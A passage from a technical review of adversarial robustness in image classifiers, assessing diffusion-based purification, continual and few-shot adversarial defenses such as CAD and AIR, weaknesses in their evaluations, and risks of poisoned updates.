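Better attacks have considerably lowered the reported robustness of diffusion-based cleaning. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, accuracy was 70.64% under the earlier attack and 46.88% under the new one. With a larger WideResNet-70-16, it fell from 71.29% to 45.31%. The WideResNet-28-10 that Dai and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 51.44% under AutoAttack at the same strength. The tests differ, so the gap of about five points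 means little, but cleaning no longer shows the large advantage it seemed to have.

AutoAttack is a poor test of this defense. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) finds that PGD is more effective against it. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that cleaning looks better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with gradients averaged over many random runs. The sensible rule is to judge each defense by whichever attack gives the lower accuracy.

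*ADBM* (2024) still considered the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, and used full gradients with many more steps and random runs. Weak tests can also make simpler cleaning methods look more robust than they are. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that, on screenshots of web shops, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defense and 8.3% against one who did.

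These figures are accuracies on single attacks or settings, so they are weak evidence of union accuracy across attack types. An "unseen" attack can also be one that the defense is well suited to stop. *MimicDiffusion* (2023) uses an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 to test its defense against unseen threats. The defense hadn't trained on that attack, but a denoiser should be good at removing faint pixel noise.

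Color changes may be harder to remove. Suppose the cleaning step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each pixel value, and an attacker has made a region of 1,024 pixels lighter by 0.06. The noise hides the change in any single pixel, but averaged over the whole region its standard deviation is only about 0.25/√1024, or 0.008, so the lighter color is still easy to detect. A slightly lighter car is also a plausible picture, so the diffusion model is unlikely to darken it again. The same may be true of StAdv, which bends outlines smoothly. Testing this would require attacks on color and position that use gradients through the whole cleaning process, as the stronger ℓ∞ tests do.

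## What if the defender has only a few examples of the new attack?

Every update described so far requires the defender to be able to run the new attack. With StAdv, for example, the defender can alter any training image against the classifier's current weights, so ten epochs on CIFAR-10 produce about half a million new adversarial images. If the defender has only caught some altered images while the classifier was in use, they may have just a hundred, all made against weights that the update will change.

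In their position paper, Dai and colleagues use the term "adversarial resilience" for the ability to recover in this situation. The goals are the same as for CAR, but the defender learns about the attack only from inputs that reach the deployed classifier and has no description of the attack method.

### What the defender lacks

Adversarial training requires the correct label for every image, and penalties such as ALR also require the unaltered original, but an intercepted image comes with neither. For example, if an intruder fools a face-authentication system, the log contains the altered photograph and an employee's name, with nothing to show that the name is wrong.

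Dai and colleagues suggest looking for a training objective that needs neither labels nor the original images, having people label a few images that a detector has flagged, or using a generative model to approximate the originals. The detector or generative model then becomes part of the defense, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

Adversarial training also tends to need many examples. A classifier that the defender keeps updating on incoming images may lose robustness before any attack arrives, because training on ordinary images alone can erode it.

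CAR avoids most of these problems by assuming that the defender can run the attack on labeled training images. A defender with only intercepted examples might sometimes be able to recreate the attack from them. For example, if the security staff can see that pixels have moved, they can write a program that moves pixels and train against it. The methods below all train directly on the examples instead, and assume that the labels are known.

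### How Continual Adversarial Defense works

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CAD that adapts to each new attack from ten labeled examples per class, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. CAD leaves the deployed classifier (the target model) unchanged. It adds a second network, the defense model, for adversarial images, and a small third network that sets how much weight each of the other two gets.

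Before deployment, the defender trains the defense model on PGD images made against the target model. When a new attack arrives, the defender freezes all the earlier layers and adds one new output per class to the last layer. In CIFAR-10, cat is class 3, so a cat altered by the initial attack is labeled 3, one altered by the first new attack is labeled 13, and one altered by the second is labeled 23. To make a prediction, the system takes the label of the highest output, divides it by ten and keeps the remainder. Labels 3, 13 and 23 all give cat, so confusing one attack with another doesn't change the predicted class.

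Even a single layer can overfit to ten images per class. CAD prepares for this during initial training by creating a placeholder for every class under every future attack, which comes to 80 for CIFAR-10 with eight attacks. The defender therefore has to guess how many attacks will come. The loss pulls each image toward its own class and away from the placeholders. Training also blends the internal activations of images from two different classes and pulls the blends toward the placeholders. This leaves the real classes in tight clusters with room between them, and the placeholder weights later serve as the starting point for new outputs.

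After each update, CAD discards the examples and stores a prototype for each class under each attack, which is the average of the defense model's internal features over the ten images. Later updates train the last layer on these prototypes and the new examples. The prototypes remain valid because the earlier layers never change. Nine attacks on CIFAR-10 need 90 prototypes. At 640 numbers each, the usual feature size for a WideResNet-28-10, they take up about as much space as 19 images.

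The third network has four layers and is trained once, on artificially perturbed images rather than any particular attack. It assigns two weights to each incoming image, and the system uses them to compute a weighted sum of the target model's and defense model's logits. Most of the weight should go to the target model for ordinary images and to the defense model for adversarial ones.

### What CAD achieved

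The first test used ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, with PGD as the initial attack and eight more attacks arriving one at a time. The averages here come from the published accuracies on the nine attacks:

| Defense | Average under attack | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | about 0% | 89.8% |
| MeanSparse (adversarial training) | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| LoRID (cleaning the image) | 76.9% | 74.0% |
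| CAD | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| CAD with unlimited examples and memory | 83.4% | 87.8% |

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used nine attacks under four limits: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0, which counts how many pixels change. After each update, they averaged accuracy over all attacks seen so far. CAD's average fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after the last attack, while the best competing method finished at 75.3%. The version with unlimited examples and memory, which trains a separate defense model for each attack, finished at 95.2%.

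These averages can hide low accuracy on a single attack. CAD averaged 82.8% over the first eight attacks and 78.2% once the ninth, SparseFool, was included. If accuracy on the first eight stayed the same, accuracy on SparseFool was only about 41%, compared with 29.7% for the target model with no defense. If SparseFool accuracy was higher than that, average accuracy on the earlier attacks must have fallen after the update. Union accuracy would have shown either problem, but the paper doesn't report it.

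On a shorter sequence of four attacks, the complete system finished with an average accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 71.8% without the placeholders and 78.5% without the prototypes. Removing the third network left accuracy under attack unchanged but cut accuracy on ordinary images from 95.8% to 55.9%.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker in these experiments knows the target model's architecture and training data but doesn't know that CAD exists. Wang and colleagues make all the adversarial images against the target model, not the combined system, so their figures don't measure robust accuracy in the sense used for adversarially trained classifiers.

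Such an attack wouldn't be difficult to set up, because CAD consists of three ordinary networks and an attacker with copies of them could run PGD through all three at once. One obvious strategy is to make the third network rely on the target model, which misclassifies almost every attacked image. A similar joint attack often evaded the checker tested by Vashagh and Razavi-Far. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* uses routers to select and combine several "defense experts", so it also needs to be tested against an attacker who targets the routers.

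The defense model's accuracy on ordinary images is another reason for doubt. Without help from the target model, it labels 55.9% of them correctly, yet it labels 94.5% of PGD images correctly, even though attacked images are normally harder to classify. It has probably learned to recognize traces that the attack leaves when used against this particular target, and an attack on a different target would leave different traces.

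CAD could still be useful against attackers who prepare images on a similar public model and never find out about the defense. But an attacker whose images stop working will suspect something has changed. The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven, because adversarially trained classifiers have no separate target model and faced black-box attacks instead.

### Remembering an attack without its images

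*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) addresses a different shortage. The defender has a full labeled training set for the new attack but can no longer use data from earlier attacks, perhaps for privacy or legal reasons. The paper's method, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), uses the previous version of the classifier in place of the earlier data.

During an update, AIR makes substitute images from the new adversarial ones and trains the updated network to give the same outputs on them as the previous network. This is called pseudo-replay, because no old attack is actually run. AIR makes the substitutes in two ways:

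- It adds random noise to an image and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. This breaks up the new attack's pattern while leaving the object recognizable.
- It blends two images, with between 30% and 70% of the first. If the previous network gives a blend of a cat and a truck 40% cat and 50% truck, the updated network learns to do the same.

A third term makes the updated network treat a new adversarial image and its noisy version alike. Zhou and Hua also tried blending the previous network's outputs for the two separate images, but this sometimes made training collapse.

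In one CIFAR-10 sequence, the classifier trained on PGD images, then on images from the one-step attack FGSM, and finally on unaltered images. The accuracies at the end, in percent, were:

| Method | PGD | FGSM | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training at each stage | 21.87 | 36.80 | 84.59 |
| AIR | 42.35 | 52.44 | 76.66 |
| Feature extraction | 44.42 | 53.63 | 73.77 |
| Joint training on all three | 44.36 | 51.35 | 70.62 |

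AIR came close to joint training without using any old data. But feature extraction, a much simpler baseline, did slightly better on both attacks. This method normally freezes the network's features and trains only the output layer. It does worse when the order is reversed and the first stage has no attack, because the frozen features then aren't robust. In that order, its final accuracy on unaltered images was 37.95%, compared with 75.75% for AIR. A defender who starts from a robust classifier might lose little by choosing feature extraction.

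The last stage of this sequence also illustrates the erosion that Dai and colleagues worry about. In a two-stage version, ordinary training after PGD training left only 15.19% accuracy under PGD, compared with 41.21% with AIR.

AIR would help a defender who never had the code for the earlier attacks and has since deleted the images. It is less useful to a defender who still has the code, because they can run those attacks again.

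### Ten examples per class on ImageNet

*Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CAD), studies a defender who gets only a few adversarial examples at each stage, usually ten per class, and can't go back to old ones. The method has three parts.

The first is an adversarial margin loss, which pushes ordinary images away from the decision boundary, where two classes have equal logits. A published summary of the work by Wang and colleagues gives the loss as

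L(x) = −min over x̂ of ‖x̂ − x‖, where the correct class ties with its closest rival at x̂

For each image, a PGD-like search looks for the nearest such tie, and training then moves the boundary further from the image. This happens before the first attack arrives, so, like CAD's placeholders, it makes room for images nobody has seen yet.

The second part replays old attacks from a statistical description of their features. The defender fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, to the network's internal features for each class under each past attack. Later updates draw artificial features from these clusters and train the output layer on them. In the supplement to *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (2026), features drawn from mixtures were closer to real adversarial features (distances of 0.87 to 1.05) than features drawn from a single cluster (1.42 to 1.74).

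With four clusters and ten images per class, each cluster is based on two or three images on average. That is very few for estimating how much each of the features varies, and a ResNet-50, the network used here, normally has 2,048 of them. The stored clusters may also go out of date if an update changes the earlier layers. CAD avoids this problem by freezing those layers.

The third part, a multi-domain balanced loss, keeps any single old attack from dominating an update. In the summary's version of the formula, an attack with above-average loss gets slightly less weight. For example, if four old attacks have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the balancing strength of 0.1 used in the experiments gives the first three a weight of 1.025 each and the last 0.925. This may make training more stable, but error-weighted replay gives high-loss attacks more weight to raise union accuracy.

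### How far to trust the few-shot results

The main ImageNet sequence consists of FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool. (CW and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.) The closest competitor was *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, or SSEAT, which replays selected adversarial images. The supplement compares the two after giving SSEAT the same margin-based pretraining, along with image blending. The accuracies, in percent, were:

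| Method | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSEAT with margin pretraining | 38.96 | 31.62 | 33.71 | 27.24 | 29.85 | 53.12 |
| Full method | 42.71 | 33.53 | 36.02 | 28.91 | 32.11 | 64.51 |

Replay and balancing therefore add about two points against most of these attacks, and considerably more on unaltered images.

The examples may matter less than the pretraining. When each stage used examples from only ten of ImageNet's thousand classes, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 25.84%, about three percentage points lower than with examples from every class. A network can hardly learn to defend a thousand classes from examples of ten, so most of its resistance must have come from something other than those examples.

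Several results in the supplement suggest that the tests may be unsound. On CIFAR-10, the method scores 70.77% under AutoAttack after seeing ten examples per class, while the WideResNet that Dai and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks with the full training set scored 51.44%. In the same comparison, a classifier with plain adversarial training scores higher under PGD (67.68%) than under FGSM (63.54%), although PGD takes many steps and FGSM takes only one. On ImageNet, the method scores higher under 50-step PGD at 16/255 (55.78%) than at 8/255 (27.66%), although the larger limit allows a stronger attack.

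Mislabeled columns could explain the last result. The other results would make sense if the test used stored adversarial images made against another network, as CAD's test did. The supplement leaves adaptive attacks to future research, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who responds to it.

### Are the attacks in these studies new types?

Dai and colleagues define an attack by its set of allowed changes, so a second search method within the same ℓ∞ limit doesn't count as a new attack. This is a serious objection to much of the work on adapting to attacks from only a few examples.

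It applies fully to CAD's ImageNet-100 experiment, where all nine attacks search for ℓ∞ changes. The results support it. On CIFAR-10, a defense model trained against only PGD already averaged 71.9% accuracy under four other ℓ∞ attacks. In contrast, the ℓ2-trained classifier scored about 2% on StAdv before it was trained on that attack. Unlimited examples and memory also improved CAD's ImageNet-100 average by less than a point, presumably because there was little left to learn.

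CAD's main CIFAR-10 sequence partly answers the objection, since its nine attacks include four real types. But CAD's average on that sequence fell to 78.2%, 17 points below the version with unlimited examples. Wang and colleagues say that defending against a growing range of attack types "remains a significant challenge".

They also report that CAD's performance levels off as it sees more attacks, so it may eventually need no further updates. After 30 simulated attacks, it averaged 88.7% on the four unseen ones, and ten more made almost no difference. But those four are all ℓ∞ attacks. The result suggests that CAD can learn most of what there is to know about one type of attack, but it is little evidence of how well CAD would handle a new type.

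The later papers meet the objection only partly:

| Experiment | Attacks in the sequence | Types of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | nine | ℓ∞ |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | nine | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, ℓ0 |
| Zhou and Hua, main tests | FGSM, PGD | ℓ∞ |
| *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, cross-norm test | three | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 |

Zhou and Hua's experiments limit both FGSM and PGD perturbations to 8/255, so accuracies under the two attacks are estimates of the same robustness, and the lower one is closer to the truth. After plain training on PGD and then FGSM, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 60.24% under FGSM and 17.14% under PGD. It had learned to resist a one-step search but had lost most of its robustness to perturbations within the limit. AIR's 43.00% under PGD is an improvement, but it comes from preserving robustness to a known type of attack, not from adding robustness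 to a new one.

Another test by Zhou and Hua does change the set of allowed images, by switching between a strong and a weak PGD attack. After training on the strong attack and then the weak one, accuracy under the strong attack was 10.89% with plain training and 29.09% with AIR. Zhou and Hua report a limit of 8/255 for the strong attack and 80/255 for the weak one, so at least one of these limits must be a mistake.

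Among the few-shot results, the cross-norm test best answers this question. According to the summary of the work by Wang and colleagues, their method achieved 38.27% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 31.48% under ℓ2 and 28.24% under ℓ1. The summary also lists a "union" score of 28.24%, compared with 24.09% for SSEAT, but the 28.24% is just the lowest of the three accuracies. The real union accuracy can't be higher than that and is probably lower.

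None of these sequences contains StAdv or ReColor, so there is no evidence yet that ten examples per class are enough to learn an attack outside the ℓp family.

### Noticing the attack

In CAD, web crawlers, the security department and users supply the examples, which are already sorted and labeled. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues make the examples by attacking training images with known labels. The system starts adapting only after somebody has noticed the attack.

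Finding a hundred examples in ordinary traffic would take a lot of work, even with a good detector. Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary images. Out of a million images, it flags 90 adversarial ones and 9,999 ordinary ones. Staff would have to check more than 10,000 images to find those 90, which is still fewer than the 100 that CAD uses for CIFAR-10.

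A real detector may do much worse on a new type of attack, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's checker did on CIFAR-10. CAD's third network is also a detector of sorts, and in CAD's own tests it restored accuracy on ordinary images without reducing accuracy under attack. It would be well suited to collecting examples if it still worked against attackers who try to evade it.

### Poisoned updates

If a defender trains on incoming images, an attacker can send images meant to damage the next version of the classifier, which is known as poisoning. The risk is greatest when updates are fully automatic, as in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network using the unlabeled images it is currently classifying. Dai and colleagues suggest test-time adaptation as a possible starting point for resilience, but cite work by Wu and colleagues showing that it is vulnerable to poisoning. Zhou and Hua note that existing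 defenses of this kind do nothing to prevent forgetting.

Small training sets make poisoning easier. Five bad images among 50,000 hardly matter, but among 100 they are 5% of the data. In CAD, one bad image in a class with ten images contributes a tenth of the prototype, and the system keeps that prototype for all later updates.

CAD's filter could also increase the share of mislabeled examples in an update. Before updating, CAD discards examples that the defense already labels correctly, since it has nothing to learn from them. Suppose an attacker posing as a helpful user gets five mislabeled images into a set of 100, and the defense already labels 70 of the other 95 correctly. The filter removes those 70 but keeps the five mislabeled images, because the defense's predictions don't match their false labels. Those five now make up a sixth of the remaining 30. Wang and colleagues don't test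 this. Having trusted staff check every label would help, but it would slow the update.

An attacker may also want to stop the classifier from learning later. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) studies "learning blockers", changes to one round's training data that are meant to disrupt learning in later rounds. It tests six blockers on three continual-learning methods, in 4,480 simulations on MNIST and a version of CIFAR-10 split into stages. A blocker that worked on a robust classifier would be particularly harmful, since the attacker could plant it before using the new attack.

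### Learning new classes under a fixed attack

Much of the research that combines continual learning with adversarial examples is about new classes. A network might learn airplanes and cars first and birds and cats later, while facing the same type of attack throughout. Mi and colleagues study this problem with a memory of 200 images.

CAD treats a cat under each new attack, for example, as a new class, so it can use methods from class-by-class learning. Zhou and Hua consider new attacks closer to a change in the source of the images, since the list of labels stays the same.

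Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, made adversarial examples against an early version of a network and used them on later versions that had learned new classes. The later versions were highly vulnerable, which Kim and Lee attributed partly to the similarity between successive versions. Existing defenses based on adversarial training didn't help enough. Short updates for a new attack probably also leave a classifier similar to its predecessor. An attacker who kept a copy of the old version could then use it to prepare adversarial images for the new one without any access to the new one.
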